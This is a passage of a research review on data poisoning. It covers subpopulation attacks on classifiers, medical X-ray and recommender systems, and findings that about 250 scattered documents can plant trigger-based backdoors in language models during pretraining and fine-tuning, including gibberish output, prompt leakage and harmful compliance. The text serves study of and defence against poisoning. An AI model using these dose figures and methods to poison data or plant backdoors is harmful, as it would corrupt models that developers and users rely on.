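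Gupta and colleagues prove their theorem only for $\delta=0$, though they think learners with a small $\delta$ are likely to behave similarly. Their claim that $\delta=0$ recovers the locally dependent learner of Jagielski and colleagues is not quite right. A learner that always predicts the most common label in the entire dataset has a $\delta$ of 0, because it gives the same answer for every member of a group, but corrupting one small group would not change its predictions. A small $\delta$ means only that a learner treats the members of a group alike, and its predictions for them can still depend on other groups.

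The proof also relies on the assumption that the learner can choose each group's label freely to minimize its training errors. A rigid model may be unable to do that. In a small simulation by Gupta and colleagues, clean examples from neighbouring groups kept the boundary of a simple linear model almost in place, while a larger neural network bent its boundary around the poisoned group. They conclude that more complex models should be more locally dependent and so easier to attack.

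However, a model that memorizes everything cannot have a small $\delta$ on a poisoned group. It reproduces the true label on clean examples and the false label on poisoned ones instead of taking a majority vote. No single pattern of predictions for the group can be close to both sets of labels, so $\delta$ must be at least 0.5.

A model may instead behave like a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the most similar training example. Suppose the groups lie far apart, the clean labels are all correct, and the poisoned examples are spread through one group in the same way as the clean ones. The chance that a new input in that group has a poisoned nearest neighbour is $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the poisoning ratio. The classifier would get a third of the group wrong at $\alpha=0.5$, half at $\alpha=1$ and two thirds at $\alpha=2$. A majority voter would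 get nothing wrong at $\alpha=0.5$ and everything wrong at $\alpha=2$. Jagielski and colleagues note that no group in their experiments fell to zero accuracy even at $\alpha=2$, so real networks evidently don't behave like pure majority voters.

### Overlap, sharing and outside information

The theorem assumes the learner has a fixed list of groups that never overlap. In practice, a comment about a Buddhist film festival resembles comments on both Buddhism and cinema, and clean examples of both may affect how a model handles it. Feldman shows that his own results still hold when groups overlap slightly. He describes the general case as much messier but thinks the basic argument for memorization still applies. That argument concerns accuracy and does not extend the impossibility theorem to overlapping groups.

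Nobody knows $k$, the number of groups, for a real corpus. Olmo 3's 9.7 billion filtered web documents average about 400 million for each of its 24 topics, but would average only 970 if divided into ten million narrower topics. The theorem gives very different limits for these two divisions, and the limit that applies depends on how the network divides the data. Feldman points out that the groups depend on the learner's internal representation and need not match human categories.

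The training labels also shape that representation. When Feldman and Zhang kept a trained network's representation fixed and retrained only its last layer, they found 38 strongly memorized examples on CIFAR-100, compared with 18,099 when they trained the whole network each time. They infer that most memorization happens in the earlier layers, which place a memorized example close to others of its class. If so, a false label might change which inputs the network represents as similar, as well as how it labels an existing group.

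The assumption that groups share nothing is probably the least realistic, and Feldman's theory doesn't depend on it. In his model, similar groups can have similar labels, and memorization is necessary only where the rest of the data leaves the label uncertain. Where related groups predict the label, a learner that uses them has evidence against the poison, and the proof's symmetry between true and false labels no longer holds. But sharing could also spread damage. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorizing rare examples helps models handle new combinations of rare features. A poisoned example of one such feature might then affect combinations that the attacker didn't poison.

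Jagielski and colleagues restrict their result to defences that involve no human input, and mention a carefully annotated validation set as a possible way around it. In the idealized model, if every group has one true label, a defender would need only one trustworthy example per group, or 10,000 checks for the dataset of a million. The defender would also need to know what the groups are, which would be harder.

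### Which learners are known to behave this way

Jagielski and colleagues write that Feldman showed that nearest-neighbour methods, mixture models and linear models with very many parameters are locally dependent. Feldman's result is narrower, because it concerns whether a learner's answer on one training example carries over to the rest of its group, not whether that answer is independent of other groups.

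| Learner | Support for group-wide decisions | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Idealized majority voter | True by definition | The learner knows the groups |
| Nearest neighbour | Short geometric argument | Groups lie far apart, and labels within each group agree |
| Linear classifier in many dimensions | Proof, for groups with one training example | Examples from different groups have almost nothing in common |
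| Wide, shallow neural network | Proof that Jagielski and colleagues cite | A particular training procedure, and not too much label noise |
| Deep neural network | Suggested by indirect evidence | Not established |

For linear classifiers, the condition is that each group's examples point nearly at right angles to every other group's. This limits what other groups can contribute, so Jagielski and colleagues' reading is reasonable in that case. But the condition takes an enormous number of dimensions. In Feldman's illustration, on the order of $n^2$ is enough, ignoring logarithmic factors, or roughly a million dimensions for 1,000 training examples. The result for shallow networks has a different weakness, because it assumes limited label noise and an attack at $\alpha=1$ makes half of the group's labels false.

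Feldman thinks deep networks probably also apply the answer from one example to the rest of its group, because their last hidden layer is known to have some properties of both nearest-neighbour and linear methods. The pairs that he and Zhang found support this for some rare images. None of these proofs covers the kinds of deep networks that developers deploy, or language models that write free text.

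## What experiments show, and which groups are easy to corrupt

The proofs don't establish whether an ordinary neural network fails on a group once false labels match or outnumber the true ones. Jagielski and colleagues tested this and found that models lost most of their accuracy on some groups, while accuracy on others barely changed. Researchers later looked for the reason, and their results complicate the idea that the smallest groups are the easiest to corrupt.

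### How the original experiments worked

Jagielski and colleagues attacked models on four datasets. UCI Adult contains 48,843 rows of US census data, from which a model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. From UTKFace, they used about 20,000 face photographs to train and test models that predict gender. IMDB consists of 50,000 film reviews, which a model classifies as positive or negative. CIFAR-10 consists of small photographs in ten classes.

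The experiments used separate parts of each dataset for training, for the attacker and for testing. The attacker used only its own part to find groups and prepare the poison, which consisted of normal members of a group, each given a wrong label.

Annotations of education, race and gender defined some of the groups in the Adult dataset, and annotations of race and age band defined some in UTKFace. A clustering program also sorted the examples in each of the four datasets into 100 groups. For the images and reviews, it used the network's internal representation of each example.

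The experiments on images and reviews compared a small model with a large one, where size mostly meant how much of the network could adapt to the poisoned data. On UTKFace, both models were the same network, already trained on ImageNet. Only the last layer, with about 8,000 parameters, was trained on the faces in the small version, while all 134 million parameters were trained in the large one. For reviews, both models were BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters, with only the final block trained further in the small version and every block in the large one. The small CIFAR-10 model was a separate, compact network trained from scratch.

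### Damage to the worst-hit groups

The table shows the average target damage over the five worst-hit clusters at three poisoning ratios ($\alpha$), in percentage points of accuracy.

| Dataset and model | Clean accuracy (%) | Average group size | Target damage, $\alpha=0.5$ | Target damage, $\alpha=1$ | Target damage, $\alpha=2$ | Collateral damage, $\alpha=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, small | 83.7 | 45 | 19.1 | 34.3 | 36.7 | 1.4 |
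| CIFAR-10, small | 80.3 | 121 | 16.3 | 32.7 | 48.0 | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-10, large | 86.3 | 181 | 29.4 | 61.6 | 62.7 | 1.3 |
| UTKFace, small | 84.6 | 48 | 9.4 | 13.2 | 33.5 | 0.3 |
| UTKFace, large | 96.3 | 38 | 24.4 | 38.5 | 43.2 | 2.9 |
| IMDB, small | 88.9 | 171 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 6.1 | −0.3 |
| IMDB, large | 91.3 | 136 | 3.5 | 12.9 | 30.3 | 0.5 |

On the large CIFAR-10 model at $\alpha = 1$, about 181 false labels, or 0.7% of the 25,000 training images, lowered accuracy on a group by 61.6 points on average. The film reviews were much harder to corrupt. The small BERT model lost only 6.1 points even when false labels outnumbered true ones two to one.

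A majority of clean labels didn't reliably protect a group. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the large CIFAR-10 model lost 29.4 points. This is close to the result for a nearest-neighbour classifier, which would get a third of the group wrong, whereas a classifier that relied only on majority vote would lose nothing.

In every pair, the attack harmed the large model more than the small one. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that larger models may learn boundaries that are more specific to each group. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the clusters depend on the representation, so the attacks on the two models in a pair probably did not target the same groups.

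The paper gives two different counts of poisoned examples for its best-known result. According to its introduction, 126 examples were enough to cause a classification error of 74% on one CIFAR-10 group. The detailed results for the large model list a target damage of 73.8 percentage points at a poisoning ratio of $\alpha = 1$ and a group size of 144, which would mean 144 poisoned images. Both numbers could be right, because the listed sizes are averages over the three poisoning ratios and the worst-hit group may differ from one ratio to the next. Alternatively, the 126 may have come from the small model, whose worst group has a listed size of 126.8. Either way, the poison was less than 0.6% of the training set.

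A similar problem affects a result on Adult, where one group lost 66.7 points at $\alpha = 2$. The text reports 48 poisoned examples, but that is the listed size of the group, so the attack probably needed about twice as many.

### Collateral damage in numbers of errors

Collateral damage of 1% or 3% can cause more errors in total than target damage of 40% or 60%, because it applies to nearly the whole test set. For the large UTKFace model at $\alpha = 1$, the five worst-hit groups had 38 training images on average, so each would have about 33 of the 6,054 test images. Target damage of 38.5 points amounts to about 13 extra errors in such a group, while collateral damage of 2.9 points amounts to about 175 outside it. For the large CIFAR-10 model, the figures are about 45 and 129.

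So the attack is selective in that it raises the group's error rate far more than anyone else's, but most of the added errors may still fall on other inputs. The face model's overall accuracy would drop by about three points, many times more than the group alone could account for. A developer with an unpoisoned model for comparison might notice the drop, but few developers would have one. The attack on film reviews comes closer to the ideal attack. Outside the group, the small BERT model improved by 0.3 points, probably because of chance variation between training runs.

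### Worst cases and typical cases

All these figures are for the worst-hit groups. Jagielski and colleagues divided most datasets into 100 clusters and reported results for the worst one, five and ten (for the reviews, they tested only a sample of clusters to save computing time). On the large CIFAR-10 model at $\alpha = 1$, the worst group lost 73.8 points, the worst five averaged 61.6 and the worst ten averaged 51.8, so the sixth to tenth groups averaged 42. On the large review model, the sixth to tenth groups averaged only about 3. The remaining groups presumably lost less, but the paper doesn't report their losses.

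Choosing the worst of many results also tends to exaggerate the damage. The UTKFace group that lost 50 points had 29 training images, so it would have about 25 test images. At that size, the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is about 10 percentage points. Chance alone can't explain a 50-point drop, but the groups at the top of such a ranking tend to be those where chance added to the real damage. Chance may also be one reason the measured damage sometimes fell as the amount of poison rose. The worst UTKFace group lost 50.0 points at $\alpha = 1$ and 45.5 at $\alpha = 2$. Jagielski and colleagues attribute such reversals to the unpredictable way neural networks settle on a solution.

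At $\alpha = 2$, two thirds of the group's training examples have a false label, so a model that learned the false answer would be fitting the majority of its data on that group. These results measure how far a model will follow a false majority within one group, and they are weak evidence that a modest amount of poison would corrupt a model.

An attacker must also know roughly how the model groups its inputs. In one test, Jagielski and colleagues attacked the large CIFAR-10 model with clusters that came from a different network. Accuracy on the five worst-hit groups fell by only about 16 points, compared with 61.6 at $\alpha = 1$ when the clusters suited the model. Quadrupling the poison from $\alpha = 0.5$ to $\alpha = 2$ raised the damage only from 15.9 to 16.1 points. Collateral damage stayed at or below 2%.

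Wrong labels alone are a fairly crude form of poison, and the damage they cause is not an upper limit, at least for small models. On the small face model at $\alpha = 1$, a slow method that also adjusted the images raised average damage over ten groups from 8.4 to 38.6 points. A faster version reached 15.5 points there but caused less damage than wrong labels alone on the large model, for which the slow method was impractical.

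### Demographic groups

Groups that people can name were mostly harder to corrupt than clusters. On UTKFace at $\alpha = 2$, the five worst-hit combinations of race and age lost an average of 19.2 points, compared with 33.5 for the five worst-hit clusters on the same small model. On Adult, the averages were 19.5 and 36.7 points.

The attack still sharply reduced accuracy for some demographic groups. Jagielski and colleagues report that accuracy for Black women who were high-school graduates fell from 91.4% to 76.7% on Adult at $\alpha = 2$. On UTKFace, accuracy for white people aged 30 to 45 fell by 15.2 percentage points. The easiest group to attack there was people over 60 whom the dataset's annotators had placed in a category for Latino and Middle Eastern faces. Accuracy for this group fell from 100% to 60%.

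That last result is probably based on very few people. The worst annotated group lost exactly 40 points at all three poisoning ratios, which is the drop that two errors among five test images would produce.

The face model received only pixels, with no separate information about race or age. An attack on one demographic group could carry over to unseen members only if the network already represented something that distinguished that group. The attack therefore also tests what the model has learned about people beyond the task it was trained on.

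### Class separability and a group's position

Rose, Suya and Evans (2023) tested thousands of groups in *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* to find out what makes a group vulnerable. They used linear support vector machines, simple classifiers that divide two classes with a straight line, or with a flat surface when the data has more than two dimensions. Their attack was stronger than random wrong labels. For each group, they recorded the smallest amount of poison that made the model misclassify at least half of the group, as a share $p/n$ of the whole clean training set.

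Their artificial data consisted of two clouds of points on a plane, one for each class. They made 1,430 datasets by varying the distance between the clouds and the proportion of random labels, then divided each dataset into 16 clusters. After they discarded the clusters on which the clean model already failed, 12,317 remained.

When the classes overlapped or many labels were random, almost every group was easy to attack. In one such dataset of 2,000 examples, the hardest group to attack took 70 poisoned examples, or 3.5%. No boundary separates clean data of this kind well, so the data hardly constrains the model. In a dataset with well-separated classes, the groups that Rose and colleagues illustrate took between 5% and 36%. Good separation therefore made groups harder to attack on average, but the difficulty also varied much more from group to group.

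How easy a well-separated group was to corrupt depended largely on its position. The same team's interactive article, *Poisoning Attacks and Subpopulation Susceptibility*, illustrates this with a group at the edge of its class, which is easy to misclassify because the boundary can tilt past it without affecting the rest of the class. A straight boundary has to cross many correctly labelled neighbours before it reaches a group in the middle, and corrupting one such group took more than 800 poisoned examples.

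Rose and colleagues measured position with what they call the model loss difference. For a group $P$ and clean training data $S_c$, it is

$$\Delta(P)=\min_{h:\ \text{err}_P(h)\ge 1/2} L(h;S_c)-L(h_c;S_c)$$

Here $h_c$ is the clean model and $L$ is the total loss on the clean data. The minimum is taken over the generated candidate models $h$ that misclassify at least half of the group. A small $\Delta$ means that some model can fail on the group and still fit the remaining data almost as well as the clean model, so clean examples outside the group do little to hinder the attack.

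This quantity correlated strongly with the amount of poison needed, but the group's size and the clean model's accuracy and loss on the group did not. In one dataset, two groups were similar in size and distance from the boundary, and the clean model classified both perfectly, yet one needed twice as much poison as the other.

Rose and colleagues repeated the test on Adult, with 15,682 training examples and groups whose members shared up to three attributes, such as occupation and education. They targeted only people who earned $50,000 or less, so a successful attack made the model overestimate their income. Of 4,338 groups, 2,736 needed at least one poisoned example. As before, difficulty correlated with the model loss difference but not with group size. The interactive article gives two cases in which the clean model made no errors. Attacking people who had never married took 1,490 poisoned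 examples, while attacking divorced craft and repair workers took 281.

Groups with nearly identical descriptions could require very different amounts of poison. Among women in clerical jobs, attacking those listed as "not in family" took poison equal to 7% of the clean training set, while attacking those listed as "unmarried" took only 2%. The interactive article appears to describe the same pair and gives their sizes as 1.3% and 1.1% of the data, so the poisoning ratios were roughly 5 and 2. To make the model fail on half of the first group, the attacker had to add about five poisoned points for each clean point in the group. With a locally dependent learner, slightly more than one would have been enough.

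The incomes of people who share a group's attributes may partly explain how easy the group is to corrupt. Rose and colleagues compared groups that each made up 1–2% of the training data and found that attacks were easier when more people with the same attributes earned over $50,000. The attacker wants the model to predict a high income for the group, and these people's true labels already support that prediction. But groups with similar proportions of high earners still differed widely in how easy they were to attack, so the proportion isn't a reliable guide.

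*Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* found that attack success is more predictable for single images in deep networks. The researchers attacked 100 aeroplane photographs from CIFAR-10, trying to get each one misclassified as each of the nine other classes. The average success rate was 79%, but 59% of the attacks succeeded every time and 17% succeeded in fewer than 40% of trials. The researchers also scored test images by how consistently clean models classified them correctly during training. Attacks succeeded about 94% of the time on low-scoring images, but as little as 47% of the time on high-scoring images for some target classes.

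This seems to conflict with Rose and colleagues' finding that clean accuracy and loss don't predict vulnerability, but the two studies differ in both the model and the target. A deep network can change its prediction for one image without changing those for nearby images, so that image's own margin may matter most, whereas a linear model can't move its boundary past a group without affecting neighbouring points. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to more complex models and that a better attack might change the ranking of groups.

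### Larger models and larger groups

Gupta and colleagues tested more complex models in 1,626 poisoning experiments. Besides the Adult dataset, they used CivilComments, a set of internet comments that a model classifies as toxic or not, and CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs that a model classifies by gender. They used annotations to define every group. The comment groups combined a theme with toxicity, as in "nontoxic, Buddhist", and the photograph groups combined features such as age and hair colour.

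Because their attacker changes existing labels, $\alpha = 2$ means that the attacker falsified two thirds of a group's original labels. An attacker who added poisoned examples instead would leave all the clean labels in place and need three times as many poisoned examples to reach the same ratio.

Larger models generally suffered more. The percentages below compare the average target damage of the largest and smallest models on each dataset.

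| Dataset | Models compared | Extra damage to the largest, $\alpha=1$ | Extra damage to the largest, $\alpha=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Logistic regression and simple neural networks | 82% | 89% |
| CivilComments | Four BERT models | 27% | 45% |
| CelebA | Three image networks (11 to 45 million parameters) | 0% | 22% |

The higher starting accuracy of larger models only partly explains this. At $\alpha = 2$, the largest comment model was less accurate than the smallest on 21 of 32 groups, and the largest photograph model was less accurate than the smallest on 6 of 8. On the other 11 comment groups, the largest model was at least as accurate as the smallest.

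Group size had an unexpected effect. Attacks did little damage to the smallest groups, averaging 0.04 on CivilComments and 0.09 on CelebA, even at high poisoning ratios. Damage rose sharply above a certain size. The models hardly differed on the largest groups, by 2 percentage points on CivilComments and 1 on CelebA at $\alpha = 2$. Gupta and colleagues reason that an attack on a large group changes so much of the training data that even a rigid model fits the poisoned data.

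The models differed most on medium-sized groups. In the group of 314 nontoxic comments about Buddhism, the smallest model, BERT Tiny, lost 2% at $\alpha = 2$, while the larger BERT Medium lost 82%. Most other comment groups of similar size showed the same pattern. Group size alone does not explain the differences, because the models differed by at most 22 percentage points in a group of 3,111 toxic comments about Black people. CelebA had too few medium-sized groups to support many conclusions.

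The results also varied by type of data. For a group that made up 3% of the training data, the largest model lost up to 80 points on Adult but only about 35 on CivilComments and 25 on CelebA. Gupta and colleagues suspect that this depends on how plainly the data shows who belongs to a group. Adult lists race and education as columns in a table, while a network has to infer age or hair colour from the pixels of a photograph. The comparison is rough, because one comment group that made up about 2% of the data lost 79 points on average.

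All the networks in these studies are small. None of those in the group experiments had more than 134 million parameters, whereas current language models commonly have billions. It is unknown whether the trend with size continues that far. The larger BERT models had probably learned better representations of language before the experiment began, so it isn't clear how much of their vulnerability came from capacity and how much from representations that already distinguished Buddhism from other topics.

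### Why a small group can be both cheap and hard to corrupt

The impossibility theorem implies that the smallest group takes the fewest false labels to corrupt, which seems to contradict what Gupta and colleagues found. Part of the conflict arises because the theorem is about the number of false labels, while Gupta and colleagues fixed the ratio $\alpha$ and measured damage. At $\alpha = 2$, their attack changed about 209 labels in the group of 314 comments and about 3,700 in a group of 5,541. An attacker who could change only a few hundred labels could not have carried out the second attack.

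That doesn't remove the conflict, because at $\alpha = 2$ a locally dependent learner would fail on groups of every size. The smallest groups probably resisted the attack because real models often don't treat a small annotated group as a single unit.

Suppose a model represents the 314 comments on Buddhism as ten separate groups, each among 1,000 otherwise similar nontoxic comments. Each neighbourhood then contains about 21 false labels, or 2%, far fewer than the true ones. The model may memorize the poisoned comments individually, but it will label most new comments on Buddhism correctly. If another model keeps all 314 in one group, apart from other comments, two thirds of the labels in that neighbourhood are false, and it will probably get most new comments wrong. This is only an illustration, but it would produce a gap like the one between BERT Tiny and BERT Medium.

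An attacker therefore needs few poisoned examples to outnumber a small group, but the attack affects the whole group only if the model has learned to treat its members alike. On this reading, the most exposed groups are those just large or distinct enough for the model to have learned them. For BERT Medium, the 209 false labels that reduced accuracy on the Buddhism group by 82% were less than 0.08% of the 269,037 training comments. Larger models seem to learn smaller groups, which would make more of the rare groups in a dataset vulnerable.

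Other results from Jagielski and colleagues support this. When they clustered CIFAR-10 images by raw pixels, the worst five groups lost 18.7 points. Attacks generally did more damage when the clusters came from deeper layers of the network, and the worst five from the last layer lost 32.7 points. The damage tended to be greater for clusters that more closely matched how the network itself sorts images. The researchers also ran an existing targeted attack against sets of 30 chosen images. It succeeded on 13.4% of the images when they came from one cluster and on 7.2% when they were random images of the same class.

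How the groups were defined also helps to explain why clusters of a few dozen faces could lose up to half of their accuracy while the smallest comment groups lost almost none. The face clusters came from a network's representation, and the comment groups came from annotators. But a group's share of the data could also matter, since a cluster of 29 faces was 0.4% of its training set, whereas a group of 29 comments would be only 0.01% of CivilComments. No experiment has separated the two explanations by varying a group's share of the data while keeping its definition and the model fixed.

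### Later tests on natural groups

Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, carried out a similar attack on a medical model. They trained a network to detect signs of pneumonia in about 18,500 chest X-rays and changed some or all of one group's positive labels to "no finding", so that the model would miss the disease in that group. They targeted 17 groups defined by sex, age or both, and reported damage in all of them except the over-80s, who were too few to include.

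The vulnerability score measures how quickly a group's rate of missed cases rises above the model's overall rate as the number of false labels grows. Women scored slightly higher than men (3.91 against 3.59). Scores varied more by age, from 0.94 (patients aged 40 to 60) to 3.85 (those under 20). The score describes a trend and can't be converted into lost accuracy.

The damage often spread to similar patients. An attack on patients aged 60 to 80 produced a score of 2.54 for that group and 1.74 for those aged 40 to 60. When Kulkarni and colleagues targeted girls and young women under 20, that group scored −0.18, while boys and young men of the same age scored 1.99. The attack seems to have affected the boys and young men instead of its intended targets. The researchers note that scores for small groups are unreliable, but the result fits the idea that poison affects the groups a model has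 formed, which may not be the ones the attacker meant to target.

The bias also carried over to X-rays from two outside collections. For patients aged 60 to 80, the score was 2.54 on the original test data and 2.45 and 2.41 on the outside collections, even though this age group was much more common in them. The bias was evidently not specific to one hospital's images.

Kulkarni and colleagues call the attack undetectable because it leaves overall performance unaffected. That is plausible for a small group, but it can't be true of a successful attack on all women or all men, because a large rise in missed cases among so many patients would lower overall performance.

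*Spattack* (2025) extends the idea to federated recommender systems, in which users' devices train a shared model without handing over their data. Its developers believe it is the first poisoning attack on chosen groups of users in these systems, and they report a better balance between the effect on the intended users and the effect on everyone else. The attacker takes part in the training, so the result is less relevant to someone who can only leave material for a crawler to collect.

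## How many poisoned examples a large training run needs, and whether later training removes the effect

The classifiers in these subpopulation experiments learned from at most a few hundred thousand examples. A language model's pretraining corpus can hold billions of documents, but it isn't obvious that an attacker would need proportionally more poisoned examples. Nearly all the experiments on this question tested backdoor attacks, which are easy to score because researchers can compare the model's output with and without the trigger.

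### Poison as a percentage of the corpus

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues were the first to test whether the effects of poisoned pretraining data persist through the later training that produces a chatbot. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on the same 100 billion tokens. In the main experiments, 0.1% of those tokens (100 million) were poisoned. Each model then went through imitation and preference training on clean data.

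Three of the four attacks used a trigger. One made the model write gibberish, one made it repeat its prompt (which may contain private information), and one was meant to make it comply with harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger and was meant to change how the model answered particular comparisons, such as which of two rivers is longer. All the attacks except the one involving harmful requests still had a measurable effect after post-training. Some models wrote gibberish in response to every prompt that contained the trigger.

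Zhang and colleagues then repeated the gibberish attack at lower poisoning rates, each a tenth of the one before. A rate of 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%. The attack still had a clear effect at 0.001%, or 1 million poisoned tokens, but not at 0.0001%, or 100,000 tokens.

Every model saw the same amount of text, so the share and the amount of poison always fell together, and the experiment couldn't show which mattered. If the share matters, poisoning 0.001% of a 10-trillion-token corpus would take 100 million tokens, but if the amount matters, 1 million might still be enough.

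### A fixed number of documents

Souly and colleagues separated the two by letting the dataset grow with the model. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that Hoffmann and colleagues had recommended as the best use of a given amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double that amount, which made eight combinations of model and dataset. For each combination, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data and ran the training three times for each number, which gave 72 models.

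The attack was again the one that produces gibberish. To measure it, Souly and colleagues used perplexity, which is low for text that a language model finds predictable and high for text that it doesn't. For a text of $T$ tokens it is

$$\text{PPL}=\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})\right)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the language model gives to each token $w_t$ after reading the ones before it. If every token had a probability of 1%, the perplexity would be 100. Souly and colleagues counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50.

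With 250 documents, the attack succeeded at every model size, and the increase at the end of training was over 200. With 100 documents it failed at every size. At 1,680 tokens per document, the successful dose for the largest model was

$$\frac{250\times 1{,}680}{260\times 10^{9}}\approx 1.6\times 10^{-6}=0.00016\%$$

of the training data. For the smallest model, on its recommended 12 billion tokens, the same 250 documents made up 0.0035%. If the percentage had been decisive, the largest model would have needed about 5,400 documents to reach the same rate.

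The earlier results fit quite well with Zhang and colleagues' threshold, which lies between 100,000 and 1 million tokens. Souly and colleagues' attack failed with 168,000 poisoned tokens and worked with 420,000, both within that range. But the comparison is rough, because the two studies used different poisoned documents and Zhang and colleagues measured success only after post-training.

The paper's title describes the number of poisoned documents needed as "near-constant", but that number could still grow slowly with the training data. The threshold was between 100 and 250 documents for every model, so it could have risen by up to 2.5 times, but not in proportion to the training data, which grew 43-fold from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. A large rise is less likely, because the attack with 250 documents was about equally strong at all model sizes.

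Model size also makes the result harder to interpret. Souly and colleagues note that larger models can learn from fewer examples, so a larger model might make up for the dilution that comes with its larger dataset. In this part of the study, only the 600-million and 2-billion-parameter models were trained on different amounts of data, and those amounts spanned only a fourfold range.

### Timing, mixing and fine-tuning

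To test a wider range of poisoning rates with less compute, Souly and colleagues took Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from halfway through its pretraining and continued training it on partly poisoned data. This time the trigger made the model switch from English to German. They varied the share of poisoned data from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack worked about equally well at every share when models had seen the same number of poisoned examples.

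The main exception was that the attack needed more poisoned examples when many of them fell in the same batch. This may be because the model has to take a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned examples, and each batch is only one step. The exception should matter little for a web-scraped corpus, where a few hundred scattered documents would mostly fall in different batches.

The amount of clean text the model had already been trained on made little difference either. Souly and colleagues trained Pythia on fully poisoned batches about a quarter of the way through pretraining, halfway through and near the end. At a fixed learning rate, the backdoor worked well after four batches in all three cases.

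Fine-tuning produced the same pattern. Souly and colleagues trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. They also fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo to switch languages. Across a hundredfold range of dataset sizes, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough to make it do so more than 80% of the time. The learning rate had a much larger effect than the amount of clean data. In a dataset of 1,000 examples, the number needed rose from 20 to 90 as the learning rate fell to a sixteenth of its highest setting.

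To describe the GPT-3.5 results, Souly and colleagues had a program search for a simple formula. For $p$ poisoned examples in a dataset of $n$, it found a success rate of

$$S(p,n)=\left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{\,p}}$$

Solving for $p$ gives

$$p=\frac{\log\!\big(\log(n/2)\,/\,\log(1/S)\big)}{\log(1/0.9)}$$

The dataset size $n$ appears inside two logarithms, so increasing it from 1,000 to 100,000 means the attacker needs only about five more poisoned examples. But the formula is only a rough guide. It puts the 80% mark at 32 to 37 poisoned examples, well below the 50 to 90 in the experiments. Souly and colleagues also warn that small changes in the data can lead the program to a different equation.

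### Where the lethal dose conjecture agrees

The lethal dose conjecture seems to suggest the opposite. Its limit of about $N/n$ poisoned examples rises with the size $N$ of the training set if $n$, the number of clean examples needed to learn the right answer, stays the same.

The argument that Wang and colleagues give for this ratio helps to resolve the conflict. Suppose there are two possible worlds, $U$ and $V$, which produce slightly different training data and in which the right answer to some input is different. Let $\delta$ be the total variation distance between them, which is roughly the fraction of examples that one would have to change to make the data from $U$ look like the data from $V$. Wang and colleagues prove that a learner needs on the order of $1/\delta$ examples or more to tell the two worlds apart. They also prove that an attacker who can add and remove examples can turn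 a training set from $U$ into one that looks exactly as if it came from $V$, by changing $\delta N$ examples on average. If the learner needs no more than about $1/\delta$ examples, then

$$n\approx\frac{1}{\delta}\quad\text{and}\quad \delta N\approx\frac{N}{n}$$

Now let $U$ be a world in which a certain string of characters means nothing, and let $V$ be identical except that gibberish follows the string in 250 documents in the corpus. A model that can learn a real but rare pattern from 250 documents will also learn a false one from that many, because it cannot distinguish the two kinds of pattern. As the corpus grows, the 250 documents become a smaller fraction of it, so $\delta$ falls, $n$ rises in proportion to $N$, and $N/n$ stays at 250.

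Wang and colleagues don't discuss this application to triggers, which is inferred from their theorems. On this reading, the conjecture is consistent with a constant number of poisoned examples when the behaviour depends on a pattern that is almost absent from the clean data. It conflicts with a constant number when the relevant clean data grows with the corpus, because $n$ then stays the same and the tolerable amount of poison should rise.

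Reaching that limit requires a defence, and Souly and colleagues used none. Deep Partition Aggregation, which takes a vote among separately trained models, would require much smaller models here. To guarantee that 250 poisoned documents can't change the result, a developer would need to split the training data into 501 parts, since each document might corrupt the model trained on its part. At 20 tokens per parameter, a corpus of 260 billion tokens is enough to train one model with 13 billion parameters. Split 501 ways, it would provide about 519 million tokens per part, enough for a model with 26 million parameters.

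That guarantee is probably much stricter than necessary. If a model needs more than 100 poisoned documents to learn the backdoor, dividing the corpus into just three parts would leave about 83 in each, and none of the models trained on those parts should learn it. The attacker could respond by planting three times as many documents. Souly and colleagues didn't test this defense, and it is unclear how several models should vote on free text.

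The conjecture considers one input at a time. According to *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023), this can overstate the power of attacks on all inputs at once, because the poison that changes one prediction may not change another. This problem is presumably milder for an attacker who targets a subpopulation, since its members resemble one another.

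### Where the percentage still matters

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, studied a different kind of damage. They corrupted a known share $\varepsilon$ of the pretraining tokens and measured how much worse the resulting model became at predicting clean text. They did not test backdoors, and they used more poison than studies of backdoors usually do. The relative increase in perplexity, $\Delta$, approximately followed a power law:

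$$\Delta(\varepsilon)\approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

Surprisingly, the exponent $a$ was not a whole number. A well-trained model is at a minimum of the loss, where the slope is zero. If a little poison moves the model's parameters by a distance proportional to $\varepsilon$, the loss on clean text should therefore rise in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$. Halder and colleagues prove that the exponent is generally 2 whenever the training objective depends smoothly enough on the poison and the minimum is well defined.

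Their explanation for other exponents involves the long tail. Rare, extreme examples carry useful information, so a learner that limits their influence loses some accuracy, while a learner that doesn't limit it gives the poison more power. The best compromise depends on how much poison there is. Halder and colleagues worked this out exactly for a simplified regression model, in which a number $q$ describes the tail and a smaller $q$ means that extreme examples are more common. They found two exponents:

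$$a=\frac{q}{q+2}\qquad\text{or}\qquad a=2-\frac{2}{q}$$

The first exponent applies when the ratio of parameters to data stays fixed as the share of poison goes to zero, and the second when data is first made plentiful relative to parameters. For $q=4$ the exponents are about 0.67 and 1.5. Cutting the share of poison to a tenth of its original value would reduce the damage about fivefold in the first case and 32-fold in the second.

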